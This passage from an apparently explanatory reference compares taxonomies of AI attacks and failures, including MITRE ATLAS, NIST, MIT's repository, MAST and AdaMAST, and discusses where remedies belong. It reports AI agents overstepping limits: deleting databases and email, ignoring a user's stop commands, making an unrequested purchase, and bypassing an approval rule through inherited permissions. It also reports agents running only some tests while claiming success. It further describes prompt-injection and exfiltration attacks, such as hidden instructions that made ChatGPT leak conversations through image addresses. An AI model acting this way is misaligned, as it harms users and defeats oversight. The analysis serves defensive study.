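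Some ATLAS entries are too broad to show where the remedy must live. The sub-technique for publishing poisoned models covers altered weights, configuration and code. Researchers at Pillar Security and Fujitsu hid instructions in the chat template, a small piece of code that formats a conversation for the model and often comes in the same file as the weights. The attack worked on eighteen models without changing any weights. A team that responded to the label "poisoned model" by retraining the model could leave the malicious template in place.

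### One attack from first step to impact

In case study CS0021, a researcher demonstrated an attack on ChatGPT when it used plugins, add-ons that let it reach outside services. The table lists the steps of the attack in ATLAS's order. Each step appears with the mitigations whose catalogue descriptions address it, and the remedy layers follow this reference's definitions.

| Tactic | What happened | Mitigations that address it | Remedy layer |
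|---|---|---|---|
| Resource Development | The researcher wrote instructions telling ChatGPT to put the user's conversation into an image's web address | None on the defender's side | None |
| Resource Development | The researcher placed them on a web page | None on the defender's side | None |
| Initial Access | A user's question led ChatGPT to fetch the page | Guardrails that screen retrieved text | Scaffolding |
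| Execution | ChatGPT followed the instructions | Guidelines in the prompt; model alignment | Scaffolding; weights |
| Exfiltration | ChatGPT displayed the image automatically, which sent the conversation to the researcher's server | Guardrails on output; output validation | Scaffolding |
| Privilege Escalation | The page could also make ChatGPT call a plugin the user had not asked for | Restricting tools once untrusted text arrives; human approval; tool permissions | Deployment architecture |
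| Impact | The user lost privacy and became an easier target | Logging, which helps to detect the leak | Deployment architecture |

Laying the attack out like this shows several places to interrupt it. The conversation would have stayed private if ChatGPT had not fetched the page, had ignored the instructions or had not loaded the image. These are like Bishop's primitive conditions, so the fix could in principle come from several layers, and the case study gives no reason to say that it must come from any particular one.

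The order of the steps can be misleading, however. ATLAS places the extra plugin call between the leak and the harm, but the conversation had already leaked by then. Blocking that call would have prevented further misuse but would not have protected the user's privacy. A defender has to check what each step did before deciding that blocking it would stop the attack.

Later case studies show how well a fix at one step works. In ZombieAgent, a demonstration by the security company Radware, hidden instructions in an email again made ChatGPT send private data out through web addresses. By then OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from building its own addresses. The researchers got round this by supplying a ready-made address for each character and having ChatGPT open them one after another to spell out the data. OpenAI's change blocked the original method, but data could still leave through web addresses.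 EchoLeak, the attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, got past defences against injected prompts and a filter on links, and also ended in a request to an attacker's web address. ATLAS makes this repetition easier to spot because it separately records the trick that starts an attack and the step at which data leaves.

### Whether a reader can sort by mitigation

MITRE labels every mitigation in ATLAS by category and by life-cycle stage. The category is Policy, Technical – AI or Technical – Cyber. Each mitigation has one or more of six stages: business and data understanding, data preparation, model engineering, model evaluation, deployment, and monitoring. If these labels matched the remedy layers, ATLAS would already have the second index that a defender needs.

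They correspond only roughly. This table counts all 37 mitigations by category. The counts add up to 39 because AI Red Team, the entry for organised attack exercises, belongs to all three categories.

| ATLAS category | Mitigations | Remedy layers among them | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical – AI | 18 | Weights, scaffolding, deployment architecture | Model alignment; prompt guidelines; human approval of actions |
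| Technical – Cyber | 13 | Mostly deployment architecture | Agent permissions; isolation; query limits |
| Policy | 8 | Institutions, deployment architecture | User training; requiring a login to use a production model |

MITRE's Technical – Cyber category is the most useful for this purpose. Someone who can change only a system's surroundings could find permissions, isolation and logging there. They would miss human approval, which MITRE files under Technical – AI, and login requirements, which it files under Policy.

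The problem is worst for the two mitigations that most need to be distinguished, Generative AI Guidelines and Generative AI Model Alignment. The first means writing better instructions into the prompt, which an application's developer can do in an afternoon. The second means training the model, which usually only the provider can do. Both have the category Technical – AI and the same three life-cycle stages, so readers can't tell them apart by their labels.

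Sorting by stage narrows the search even less. Twenty-six of the 37 mitigations have the Deployment label, and 27 have more than one stage. PromptRiskDB's *Deployment AI Mitigations* shows that such an index is easy to build, but it lists 24 defences, including tool permissions, so readers still have many to choose from. The label can also mislead readers who want to know which layer a remedy belongs to, since model alignment is labelled Deployment although it changes the weights.

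Adding a layer label to each of the 37 entries would be a modest change, though MITRE would first have to split some of them. Generative AI Guardrails, for instance, combines text filters and standing instructions with permission checks and human approval. The entries also advise using guidelines, guardrails and alignment together, so MITRE evidently doesn't expect defenders to rely on a single layer. Labels would still help defenders see which parts of that advice they can carry out themselves.

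### How ATLAS and OWASP match

Ogbanufe and Agrawal (2026), in *Governing AI Threats Through Adversarial Threat Frameworks*, tested how well the two best-known security lists, the OWASP Top 10 and MITRE ATLAS, fit together. They used directed content analysis, coding 52 ATLAS case studies against an existing set of categories, the OWASP Top 10. Fifty-two was the number of case studies in the whole ATLAS catalogue after the February 2026 additions.

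A comparison of OWASP's categories with ATLAS found substantial but uneven alignment, with three kinds of gaps. Some OWASP categories are underrepresented in ATLAS. Some vulnerabilities are specific to one type of input, such as text or images. OWASP also has no categories for attackers' preparations.

The ATLAS case studies only partly match OWASP's ten categories of risk for LLM applications. The case studies come from attacks, so few are likely to involve Misinformation, an OWASP category that often has no attacker. Other cases involve systems that the OWASP list doesn't cover because they aren't LLM applications. In one, a man collected stolen identities, photographed himself in wigs and got past a face-matching system used for unemployment claims, receiving at least $3.4 million. OWASP's categories also leave out preparation, such as the first two steps of the ChatGPT attack, writing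 the instructions and putting them on a web page.

The gap on preparation probably matters least for choosing a remedy, because a defender can't stop a stranger from writing a web page. Knowing how attackers prepare may still help her detect them sooner. The shortage of cases in some OWASP categories is more serious, because a team that relies on ATLAS for examples will find few in those categories and may conclude that the risk is small. We can't tell from the comparison which list is more accurate, and both may be missing failures that nobody exploited, published or submitted.

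### NIST's taxonomy

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, maintains a taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on systems that learn from data and defences against those attacks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is the previous edition. NIST published a draft of the next one, Special Publication 2400-102 E2026, on 9 November 2026 and is taking comments until 18 December.

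*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026) classifies attacks by several features: the type of machine learning, the stage of the life cycle at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. The classification is meant to give standards writers a common language. ATLAS describes how an attack unfolds, while these features show how it compares with other attacks. The ChatGPT attack targeted a generative model already in use to obtain private data. The attacker could control a web page the model would read, and needed no knowledge of the weights.

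An attack and its remedy can belong to different stages, as PoisonGPT shows. In this ATLAS case study, researchers edited the weights of an open model so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. They uploaded it to a public repository under a name one letter different from the original's. The altered model's accuracy on a standard test differed by only 0.1%, so ordinary testing would be unlikely to expose it. Although the attack was on the weights, a company that downloaded the model by mistake would need to check the publisher and the file before using it, which is a matter of deployment architecture and company procedure rather than retraining.

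An attacker's capabilities are a better guide, because removing one is a remedy. If an attack depends on sending a model many questions, the service can limit how many each customer sends. But this can be hard to enforce when an attacker uses many accounts. Anthropic reported that three Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000 accounts to send its Claude models some 16 million queries, to train their own models on the answers. That averages fewer than 700 queries per account, which might not exceed a limit set for ordinary users. MITRE therefore advises watching for attackers who spread their requests this way.

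Apostol Vassilev, a co-author of both editions of the NIST taxonomy, told Nextgov/FCW that attacks were more numerous and more powerful than the available mitigations, and that all models are vulnerable at every stage of development and use (*NIST releases finalized guidelines on protecting AI from attacks*, 2025). The 2026 draft describes methods for "mitigating and managing the consequences" of attacks, which allows for some attacks succeeding. This possibility supports Wilson's argument for controls outside the model and makes quick detection important.

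### Failures with no attacker

The main objection to both schemes is that many AI failures involve no attacker. Each of ATLAS's 16 tactic descriptions begins with the words "The adversary is", and NIST classifies attacks by the attacker's goals and knowledge. Neither scheme has an obvious category for a chatbot that invents a refund rule. The break-ins during cybersecurity tests in 2026, which a later section covers, are also hard to classify, in their case because the model itself was the attacker.

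ATLAS leaves out failures that involve no adversary, as two cases with similar stakes show. In July 2025 someone slipped code into Amazon's Q extension, a coding assistant, that told an agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon shipped the code in a release, but a syntax error kept it from running, so it deleted nothing. ATLAS records this as an incident. The agent at PocketOS did delete a production database, but no adversary was involved, so there is no tactic with which to begin an ATLAS entry.

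ATLAS includes a model's false statements only when somebody exploits them. In one case study, researchers asked ChatGPT to recommend software packages and noted the ones it invented. They uploaded an empty package under one of the invented names and counted more than 30,000 downloads. ATLAS treats the invented package as something an attacker discovers. If nobody had registered the name, the same wrong answer would have led to a failed installation, and there would have been no attack to record.

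Both schemes do what they set out to do. Cunningham and Dotter present ATLAS as a record of adversaries' behaviour, and NIST's title limits its taxonomy to "adversarial machine learning". Omitting failures that involve no attacker is therefore not a defect in either scheme, and security teams benefit from a catalogue that follows an attacker's reasoning from step to step. It is a mistake, though, to use either scheme as a complete list of what can go wrong with AI.

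ATLAS's focus on attacks is harder to justify for its mitigations, which already cover other failures. MITRE recommends checking answers against trusted sources to catch hallucinations, and training models to reduce bias. Least privilege and human approval would have helped at PocketOS, and would also help against the malicious PDF that HiddenLayer, a security company, used to make Anthropic's computer-use agent delete a user's files. An engineer who finds a database missing may not know for days whether an attacker tricked the agent or the agent made a mistake. She would need to know which it was to file the event in ATLAS, but she can revoke the agent's permission to delete databases before she finds out.

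## Academic taxonomies of risks, incidents and components

Academic researchers have built taxonomies that cover failures without an attacker. Some sort the risks that experts have warned about, while others start from past incidents or from the parts of an AI agent. These taxonomies help people find and compare problems, but they are less useful for choosing a repair, because a failure is often best fixed somewhere other than where it arises.

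### The MIT AI Risk Repository

The AI Risk Repository is a public database run by a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *The AI risk repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) describe how they extracted 1,725 risks from 74 existing taxonomies and frameworks. Their literature search, with some early suggestions from experts, found 17,288 records, of which 43 met their criteria. Between May 2024 and December 2025, experts recommended another 31 documents that qualified.

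To categorize such a mixed collection, the group then took a published taxonomy, tried to code the risks with it, and changed its categories until they fit. They repeated this with a different taxonomy, which gave them two schemes.

The Causal Taxonomy classifies each risk by three factors. *Entity* is whether a human or an AI system caused it, *intent* is whether the outcome was expected, and *timing* is whether it occurs before or after deployment. Each factor also has an "other" option for unclear or mixed cases. The shop chatbot's invented refund rule would be an unintentional risk caused by AI after deployment.

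The Domain Taxonomy sorts by type of hazard or harm. It has seven domains, divided into 24 subdomains:

- discrimination and toxicity
- privacy and security
- misinformation
- malicious actors and misuse
- human-computer interaction
- socioeconomic and environmental harm
- AI system safety, failures and limitations

The refund rule belongs under misinformation, in the subdomain "false or misleading information". A risk can belong to several domains.

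Of the 1,480 risks that Slattery and colleagues could code by cause, they attributed 42% to AI systems and 38% to human decisions. They classed 62% as arising after deployment and 13% as arising before it. These percentages reflect how often people write about a risk, not how often failures occur, so ten frameworks that each warn about deepfakes would add ten entries.

The repository is better for finding what a list has left out. The average framework covers only 8 of the 24 subdomains, and just 7% of frameworks mention risks from several AI agents interacting. Slattery and colleagues haven't yet tested whether outsiders would categorize a new risk the same way they would, so it is unclear whether the scheme has the consistency that Bishop and Bailey asked of a taxonomy.

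### When a risk arises and where to fix it

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* defines "pre-deployment" and "post-deployment" only by when the risk occurs. The terms are not advice to fix the model before release or to watch it afterwards.

Suppose a company trains a hiring model on biased records. The risk arises before deployment, but an employer who has already bought the model can reduce the harm by having people review the applicants it rejects. Conversely, if a chatbot reveals a private phone number that it memorised in training, the leak occurs after deployment, but the developer could have prevented it by removing the number from the training data. A filter on the chatbot's output might also stop the leak. This second case is hard to assign to one period, because the chatbot memorised the number before release and disclosed it afterwards.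 Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that developers now release, monitor and retrain models in continuous cycles, which makes the two periods harder to separate.

The entity category has the same limit, and here their advice goes too far. They suggest that regulators could address risks from human decisions through training requirements, and risks from AI actions through technical standards. When a criminal clones a voice to defraud a bank's customers, the cause is human, but training won't stop him. The bank might stop him by calling customers back before moving large sums. At PocketOS, an AI agent deleted the database, but better staff training on where to keep access tokens could have helped.

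*Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025), a separate taxonomy from the same group, sorts 831 mitigations from 13 frameworks into four categories and 23 subcategories. Governance and oversight controls are mostly institutional measures, as are transparency and accountability controls. Operational process controls range from audits to limits on who may use a system. Technical and security controls combine model alignment, which changes the weights, with content filters and server security. The subcategories are more useful than the categories for finding a remedy layer, since model alignment and access management each have their own subcategory.

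Keeping the lists of risks and mitigations separate makes sense, because a risk can have many mitigations, each of which can also reduce other risks. But someone who looks up a risk doesn't automatically find out what to do about it. The MIT AI Risk Initiative has built a prototype, the AI Risk Navigator, to connect its collections. It also asks AI assistants that use its data to "clearly separate mitigation actions from evidence about their effectiveness". That distinction matters when researchers count what organisations did after real failures.

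### Responses to 9,705 incident reports

Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, extend MIT's list of mitigations with responses that organisations, courts and others made to actual incidents. The first version of the paper, in March 2026, had a bolder title, *When AI Fails, What Works?*

Their 9,705 entries come from three public collections of AI incidents: the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, which supplied nearly three quarters of the entries. Each entry is represented by one news article. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini read every article and extract whatever anyone did in response to the incident. It found no response in 2,803 articles, and a formatting fault lost nine more entries, which left 6,893. The same model then gave each remaining entry up to five labels from a list of 32.

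Twenty-three of the labels are MIT's subcategories, and the researchers added nine from patterns in the data. In all three collections, operational process controls received the most labels (30% to 35%), followed by transparency and accountability controls (26% to 30%). The table shows the four categories the researchers added, with ranges across the three collections. One entry can count in several rows. The last column applies this reference's definitions.

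| Added category | Examples | Share of classified entries | Remedy layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal, regulatory and enforcement actions | A lawsuit; a regulator's order | 33.5–44.6% | Institutions |
| Corrective and restrictive actions | Disabling a feature; blocking access in one country | 19.5–25.2% | Scaffolding, deployment architecture |
| Financial, economic and market controls | Compensation; removal from an app store | 12.6–15.8% | Institutions |
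| Avoidance and denial | Publicly rejecting responsibility | 3.3–4.4% | None |

The labelling is fairly consistent. Two people independently labelled 300 entries, and their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The model agreed with each of them more closely than they agreed with each other, at 0.84 and 0.88. However, the people and the model saw only the names of the labels, not the definitions. The scores therefore show that readers understand the names in much the same way, but give little evidence of whether the labels match the definitions.

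These figures don't show which responses work. The two most frequent labels, incident investigation and incident reporting, make up about 18% of the total, and neither activity changes an AI system by itself. Some of the recorded responses may never have happened, because the researchers counted announcements as well as completed actions. Other responses were temporary. In January 2023 the technology site CNET told its staff it would stop using AI to write articles after errors in earlier ones, but by February it was reportedly preparing to start again.

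Even a response that did happen is hard to evaluate from a news story. In 2023, after a data breach exposed ChatGPT users' conversations and payment details, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing Italian users' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it after correcting several of the violations the authority had found. The labels record the order and the block, but not the change that would prevent users from seeing each other's conversations, which an engineer with a similar system would want to know. Blocking a whole country stops the failure there only by giving up the service, so it doesn't count as a fix.

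To learn which responses work, researchers would have to track similar incidents that drew different responses and count how often each failure recurred. They would also need to know how much people used each system, since a failure can become rarer just because customers leave. Severity would complicate the comparison. People sue more readily after deaths than after small errors, so lawsuits could look harmful merely because they follow the worst incidents. Popchanovska and colleagues plan to link responses to recurrence and recovery time. They now state that their taxonomy describes responses without showing whether they work, and their new title is more accurate.

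The shares would also mislead anyone who used them to decide where remedies belong. Lawsuits and fines are public, but companies seldom tell journalists when they retrain a model or edit a prompt. News reports therefore overstate the role of institutions and understate changes to weights and scaffolding, as the researchers warn in different terms.

### Sorting by component

Engineers often prefer to classify a vulnerability by the part of the system where it arises, because each team can then look up the weaknesses of the part it builds. One such classification divides an agent into four components, which are different from the four remedy layers.

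| Component | What it does | Vulnerabilities that arise there |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Takes in messages, documents and tool results | Prompt injection; jailbreaks, which talk a model out of its safety rules |
| Brain | Reasons, plans and remembers | Hidden triggers planted in training; poisoned memory |
| Action | Calls tools and runs code | Misused tools; escape from an isolated environment |
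| Interaction | Exchanges messages with other agents and shared stores | Forged messages; one agent impersonating another |

Attacks often pass from one component to another. For example, suppose an agent analyses spreadsheets by writing and running Python code. An attacker uploads a spreadsheet with hidden instructions, which the model reads as part of its task, and it writes code that sends files from the server to the attacker. The vulnerability arises in the perception component, where untrusted text is treated as an instruction, but the harm happens in the action component, when the code runs.

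A team that chose its remedy by where the failure originated would filter uploaded spreadsheets. The filter would have to recognise every way of wording or disguising such an instruction, and attackers can keep trying new ones. Running the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no network connection and no access to other files, blocks the theft however the instruction was worded. The sandbox can have flaws, and it must still let the agent do its analysis. But it is the better place to start because it protects the files even when everything earlier in the chain has failed.

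The sandbox does not stop a slightly different attack, in which the hidden instruction tells the agent to report that a loss-making product is profitable. The agent can write this false summary without using the network or any other file. The remedy then has to be a model that resists such instructions, a filter that catches them, or a person who checks the figures. Both attacks arise in the same component and use the same trick, but they need different repairs because they cause different harms.

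Sometimes the remedy does belong in the component where the failure arose. If an attacker forges messages between two agents, requiring a cryptographic signature on each message fixes the problem in the interaction component. But a signature proves only who sent a message. If a poisoned document has misled the sender, the receiving agent will get a bad instruction with a valid signature.

Component labels are still a good guide to where to test. The best place for a repair is often closer to the harmful action, because there are many ways to mislead a model but usually fewer ways for it to delete a database or send a file.

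### Failures between people and agents

A list of an agent's components leaves out the person using it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) classifies failures by what the people involved could see, stop or undo. The researchers drew 695 incidents from 2016 to 2026 from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, two of the collections that Popchanovska and colleagues used. They developed 12 failure modes from these incidents and grouped them into three stages: during the interaction, when something has gone wrong, and over time. Two of the researchers independently coded a fifth of the incidents, and their agreement on the modes had kappas between 0.74 and 0.93.

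An incident can involve several modes. The most common is *boundary violation*, in which an agent does more than the user thought they had asked for, with 261 incidents. *Unclear provenance*, in which people can't tell where information came from or whether anyone checked it, occurs in 224. Each incident is also coded for autonomy, which depends on how much the agent does between the points where a person is involved. Of the 60 incidents in which somebody saw the problem but had no time to act, 54 were at high autonomy, whereas 49 of the 54 incidents of unhealthy dependence on an agent were at low autonomy.

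Wang and colleagues argue that many of these failures arise from the configuration rather than from the person or the model alone. By configuration they mean how much the agent completes before a person is involved again, whether that involvement comes before any serious action, and whether the result can be undone. For example, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31 on his card. If the agent had been set up only to report what it found, the same request would have produced a list of prices, so the configuration contributed to the failure along with any looseness in the request or error by the model.

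Another case is harder to blame on the user. A director of alignment at Meta watched an OpenClaw agent start deleting her email and repeatedly told it from her phone to stop. It deleted more than 200 messages before she reached her computer and shut the program down. Her instruction was clear, and she gave it in time to save some of the messages, but she had no stop button that worked without the agent's cooperation. In this reference's terms, such a button is part of the scaffolding or the deployment architecture.

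The researchers also warn against relying on any one of four safeguards: lower autonomy, approval steps, tests of the model, and a long record without trouble. An accident at Amazon Web Services in December 2025 shows how an approval step can fail. Two people normally had to approve changes to live systems there, but Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had inherited an engineer's elevated permissions, which let it bypass that rule. It deleted and rebuilt an environment, and a service in mainland China was down for about 13 hours.

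Their argument about lower autonomy is weaker. Because all 12 modes occur at both levels, they say that lowering autonomy changes the form a failure takes, not whether a deployment produces one. That doesn't follow, because a failure can occur at both levels and still be a hundred times rarer at one. Incident databases can't be used to compare the rates because they don't record the tasks that went well. The researchers acknowledge that the high-autonomy incidents are mostly recent, so some of the differences may come from newer products.

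Incident reports also cannot prove that the configuration caused an accident, since each accident happened under only one configuration. Wang and colleagues propose the right experiment, in which the model and the task stay the same and the configuration varies. For each mode, they would ask whether the user could have seen, stopped and undone the failure. If researchers also measured failure rates and lost usefulness, this would be very close to the test of whether a layer can fix a failure with the weights held constant.

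### Uses for regulators, engineers and users

The four ways of sorting suit different people. The table gives the most practical use of each.

| Sorted by | Regulator | Engineer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | Find risks that a draft law omits | Use the 24 subdomains as a design checklist | Learn what could go wrong before adopting a system |
| Response to incidents | See which responses become public, and which never do | Find precedents for an incident plan | See what redress other people obtained |
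| Component | Ask for tests of each part of an agent | Decide where to look for weaknesses | Very little, since most users can't see the components |
| Interaction | Require reports to say how independently an agent was acting | Check what a user can stop or undo | Ask about those controls before delegating a task |

Policy researchers already sort documents by risk. MIT's researchers and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, have mapped more than 1,000 governance documents to several taxonomies, including one of AI risks, according to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026). A regulator could use such a map to see that, say, many documents mention privacy and few mention interacting agents. The map wouldn't show whether the rules in those documents reduce the risks they mention.

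The AI Incident Database offers MIT's two taxonomies and another that covers the technical failures behind an incident, so a single incident can be labeled under several schemes. But Wang and colleagues found that neither this database nor AIAAIC records how many actions an agent took after the last human input, whether there was a checkpoint, or whether anyone could reverse the result. An engineer would need those details to choose between a narrower permission, an approval step and a better backup.

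## Taxonomies sorted by repair, tested on working agents

The log of an agent's run, called a *trace*, lists its messages, tool calls and results in order, and usually includes details that incident databases leave out. Researchers have begun to build failure taxonomies from traces, and a few sort failures by where the repair would go. Researchers can test such a taxonomy by repairing the agent and running it again.

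### MAST

The best-known taxonomy built from traces is MAST, which covers systems where several agents share a task. Mert Cemri and colleagues, most of them at the University of California, Berkeley, published it in 2025 in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* Expert annotators read 150 traces without a prepared list, named the failures they saw, and revised the names until they agreed on how to apply them (Cohen's kappa of 0.88). The full collection has more than 1,600 traces. MAST has 14 failure modes in three groups: flaws in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and weak verification of the result. According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), MAST's results suggest that poor coordination and design flaws do as much harm as errors by individual models.

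The MAST team also altered ChatDev, a system whose agents play the staff of a software company. With the model unchanged, clearer role descriptions raised its success rate on a set of programming tasks by 9.4 points, and a reorganised workflow with more checking raised it by 15.6 points. The team argued that better base models would not remove all the failures, because a badly organised group of capable agents can still fail.

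The ChatDev experiment supports only part of that argument. It shows that changing the scaffolding can prevent some failures while the weights stay fixed. Testing whether a better model would also have prevented them requires keeping the original scaffolding and replacing the model. The models in those traces, such as GPT-4o, are also much less capable than current ones, so MAST's counts are weak evidence of how often each failure happens today.

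### How AdaMAST builds a taxonomy

A fixed list like MAST can't cover failures that depend on a particular system's roles or subject. For example, an agent for programming contests may choose a fast but short-sighted method on a problem that needs a more thorough one. Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026), several of whom had worked on MAST, present AdaMAST in *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them*. This program writes a new taxonomy for each agent system from that system's traces.

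AdaMAST sorts failures into three top-level groups, or axes, each corresponding to a kind of repair. Only these axes stay the same from one system to the next. System-axis failures, such as a final answer in the wrong format in a system for olympiad mathematics, require repairs to the harness around the agents. Role-axis failures, such as a coordinator combining contradictory answers, require changes to one agent's role. Domain-axis failures require knowledge of the task, such as a reminder to check edge cases.

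To fill in the axes, an LLM first reads a sample of traces and describes the task, the agents' roles and recurring signs of trouble, such as loops and tool errors. It then proposes named failures, called codes, for each axis. Later steps merge duplicates and reject codes without evidence in the traces. In 203 recorded runs, the median number of codes fell from 24 to 20. Taxonomies for six domains shared few codes, with an average overlap of 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1.

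The draft taxonomy must then pass an agreement test. Four LLM annotators label five traces that AdaMAST set aside, and the program accepts the taxonomy if their average pairwise kappa on broad failure areas is at least 0.75 and the codes cover enough of the failures. Otherwise it merges, adds or relabels codes and tries again, for up to five rounds. The annotators decide together which errors occurred and develop shared decision rules, so they should reach the threshold more easily than annotators who had never conferred. Cemri and colleagues point out that passing the test shows only that annotators can apply the codes consistently, not that the codes are correct.

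The check on correctness used TRAIL, a benchmark of 117 traces that four software-engineering experts had annotated with a hand-made list of 20 categories. A panel of LLM annotators labelled the traces once with TRAIL's list and once with AdaMAST's codes, following the same instructions. The panel's agreement with the experts was 0.516 using TRAIL's list and 0.682 using AdaMAST's codes. These figures measure agreement on broad failure areas, so they are weaker evidence about individual codes.

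### What the codes did for coding agents

Cemri and colleagues tested the codes on SWE-agent and Claude Code, two programs that let a model edit and test software. Both tried to fix the same 50 bugs from real projects. At set checkpoints, the agent paused, checked its recent steps for the failures on its list, and tried to repair any it found. The table gives the share of bugs resolved.

| Feedback at the checkpoints | SWE-agent with GPT-5, one run | Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5, three runs |
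|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 64.0% |
| Free-text reflection | 60% | Not tested |
| MAST's 14 modes | 68% | 67.3% |
| AdaMAST's codes | 70% | 70.7% |

On SWE-agent, AdaMAST's two-point lead over MAST is a single bug, 35 resolved instead of 34. Most of the improvement there came from making the agent stop and check its work against some list. On Claude Code, the lead is larger but still small, at about 106 resolved attempts out of 150 against 101. Both models date from 2025, and stronger ones may need such reminders less.

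The researchers also compared the failures in one of the Claude Code runs, using an LLM judge that was not told which feedback the agent had received. The most common failure, running only some of the tests and reporting success, occurred 21 times without feedback, 17 with MAST and 23 with AdaMAST, even though AdaMAST's list named it. But on SWE-agent, patches with unwanted contents fell from 13 to none. Naming failures for an agent evidently prevents some of them but not others.

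AdaMAST did better as a guide for redesigning agents. In this experiment, a search program repeatedly rewrote an agent system's code based on diagnoses of its failures. On 655 olympiad problems that the search had not used, the starting design scored 84.6%. The search reached 87.9% with free-text diagnoses, 89.5% with MAST and 91.9% with AdaMAST. The test set is large enough for a gap of this size to be meaningful for these particular designs, but each search ran only once, and a second run could have found a better or worse design.

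### Whether sorting by repair helped

The gains so far are evidence for AdaMAST's codes but not for sorting them by repair, since an agent with the same codes in alphabetical order might have done just as well. Cemri and colleagues directly compared the full taxonomy with a flat list of codes, with three runs on each of two benchmarks. The full taxonomy scored 3.3 points higher on TheoremQA, a set of mathematics problems, and 1.7 points higher on the science questions of MMLU-Pro, but the researchers judged neither difference conclusive.

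The differences are tiny. The main experiments used 30 TheoremQA problems and 40 MMLU-Pro questions. If the comparison used the same sets, sorting added three correct answers out of 90 on TheoremQA and two out of 120 on MMLU-Pro. A related test on TheoremQA showed no clear benefit from using codes. Codes and raw trace excerpts both averaged 56.7%, and a prose summary of the same evidence averaged 61.1%. Variation between runs was large enough to explain the gap.

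These experiments don't test the main reason to sort failures by remedy, which is to send each one to people who can repair it. Such labels are of little use to a program that can edit any part of the agent, but they might be much more useful to a company with separate teams for prompts, permissions and training. The company could test this by sorting half its failure reports by remedy and comparing their repair times with those of the other half.

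The three axes also cover much less than the four remedy layers. At one point in the olympiad search, codes from all three axes led to a new checker for final answers, a pool of competing solvers, and a prompt reminder about edge cases, all of which are changes to the scaffolding. No axis covers the weights, because Cemri and colleagues designed AdaMAST to improve agents without retraining them. On TheoremQA, for instance, AdaMAST classifies stopping halfway through a derivation under the domain axis, where the remedy is to supply task knowledge, though a provider might do better to train the model to finish.

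Still, scaffolding can reduce failures that seem to come from the model itself. When a judge labelled the failures on the 655 olympiad problems, the solver's poor reasoning was the main fault 67 times in the starting design and 34 times in AdaMAST's best design, though both used the same model. The best design runs four versions of the solver and can call the model up to 25 times per problem. Retraining might bring the same improvement with fewer calls, but nobody tested that here.

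### Repairing the scaffolding from failed runs

HarnessFix, the system described in *From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents*, both diagnoses failures and repairs them. It uses seven categories from earlier work, each corresponding to a part of the harness. The last column of the table applies this reference's definitions.

| Part of the harness | A typical flaw | A typical repair | Remedy layer |
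|---|---|---|---|
| Execution environment | One run leaves changes that affect the next | Isolate files and network access | Deployment architecture |
| Tool interface | Nothing checks the values sent to a tool | Validate them before the call | Scaffolding |
| Context and memory | Important evidence is missing or out of date | Keep it in the model's summary | Scaffolding |
| Lifecycle | The agent repeats an action that doesn't work | Limit retries | Scaffolding |
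| Observability | Logs lack the details needed for a diagnosis | Record each tool call and result | Scaffolding, deployment architecture |
| Verification | Checks accept unfinished work | Demand evidence before the agent may finish | Scaffolding |
| Governance and security | The agent has excessive permissions | Apply least privilege and require approvals | Deployment architecture |

The researchers based the repairs on what developers had done in 30 popular open-source agent projects. Of about 57,780 issues, code changes and other development records, 45.3% concerned the harness. Nearly every project had flaws in its lifecycle, tools or logging. As with Orthogonal Defect Classification, these counts cover only repairs that developers could make, so they cannot show how many failures require retraining.

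HarnessFix divides the work among four LLM agents. The first converts the trace into a standard form and links each step to the code, prompt or setting that shaped it. The second identifies the steps responsible for the failure and groups similar diagnoses. The third writes a patch, using only the kinds of repair that suit the flaw. The fourth checks that the patch stays within its intended scope, reduces the failure and doesn't cause too many new failures.

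In one example from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps, the agent sends a request to a payment service, and the log marks the step as a success even though nothing observable changed. A check that stops the agent from declaring the task complete without evidence of the payment is a more dependable repair than a prompt reminding it to be careful.

HarnessFix improved performance over the original harnesses by 6.3% to 18.4% on four benchmarks and beat harnesses designed by people. This is good evidence that changes around the model, which are usually cheaper than retraining, can prevent a useful share of failures. It doesn't show that the harness caused each repaired failure, because HarnessFix can't propose changes to the weights.

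### Sorting by owner

*Evaluation Blindness*, by the independent researcher Priyanka Bajaj, applies its six team-based classes to 50 incidents. Of these, 36 came from public sources such as court records and company reports, and the other 14 were synthetic composites that Bajaj built from anonymised patterns in companies. All six operations cases were synthetic, so the paper did not test that class on any public incident.

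An engineer at Meta independently labelled 20 of the incidents, using only the class definitions and the incident descriptions. The labels all matched Bajaj's, for a kappa of 1.00, but 20 cases are too few to establish perfect reliability. Two people who disagreed on 14% of incidents in general would still have about a one in twenty chance of agreeing on 20 in a row. The engineer had also written a paper that Bajaj discusses as related work. Bajaj discloses this in a footnote and in the acknowledgments, and states that the engineer finished the labelling before the two discussed the definitions. A larger study with several annotators unconnected to the project would be more convincing.

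The agreement also conceals a problem with the sorting itself. Both annotators put two cases of invented legal material in the governance class, safety and compliance, because of the legal consequences, while noting that the mechanism was the model's hallucination. Their rule for these cases was therefore to sort by harm, not by the part that failed. A compliance team may be the right one to manage the damage, but it would probably have to ask the application's developers to prevent the next case. (A later section discusses what such cases need.)

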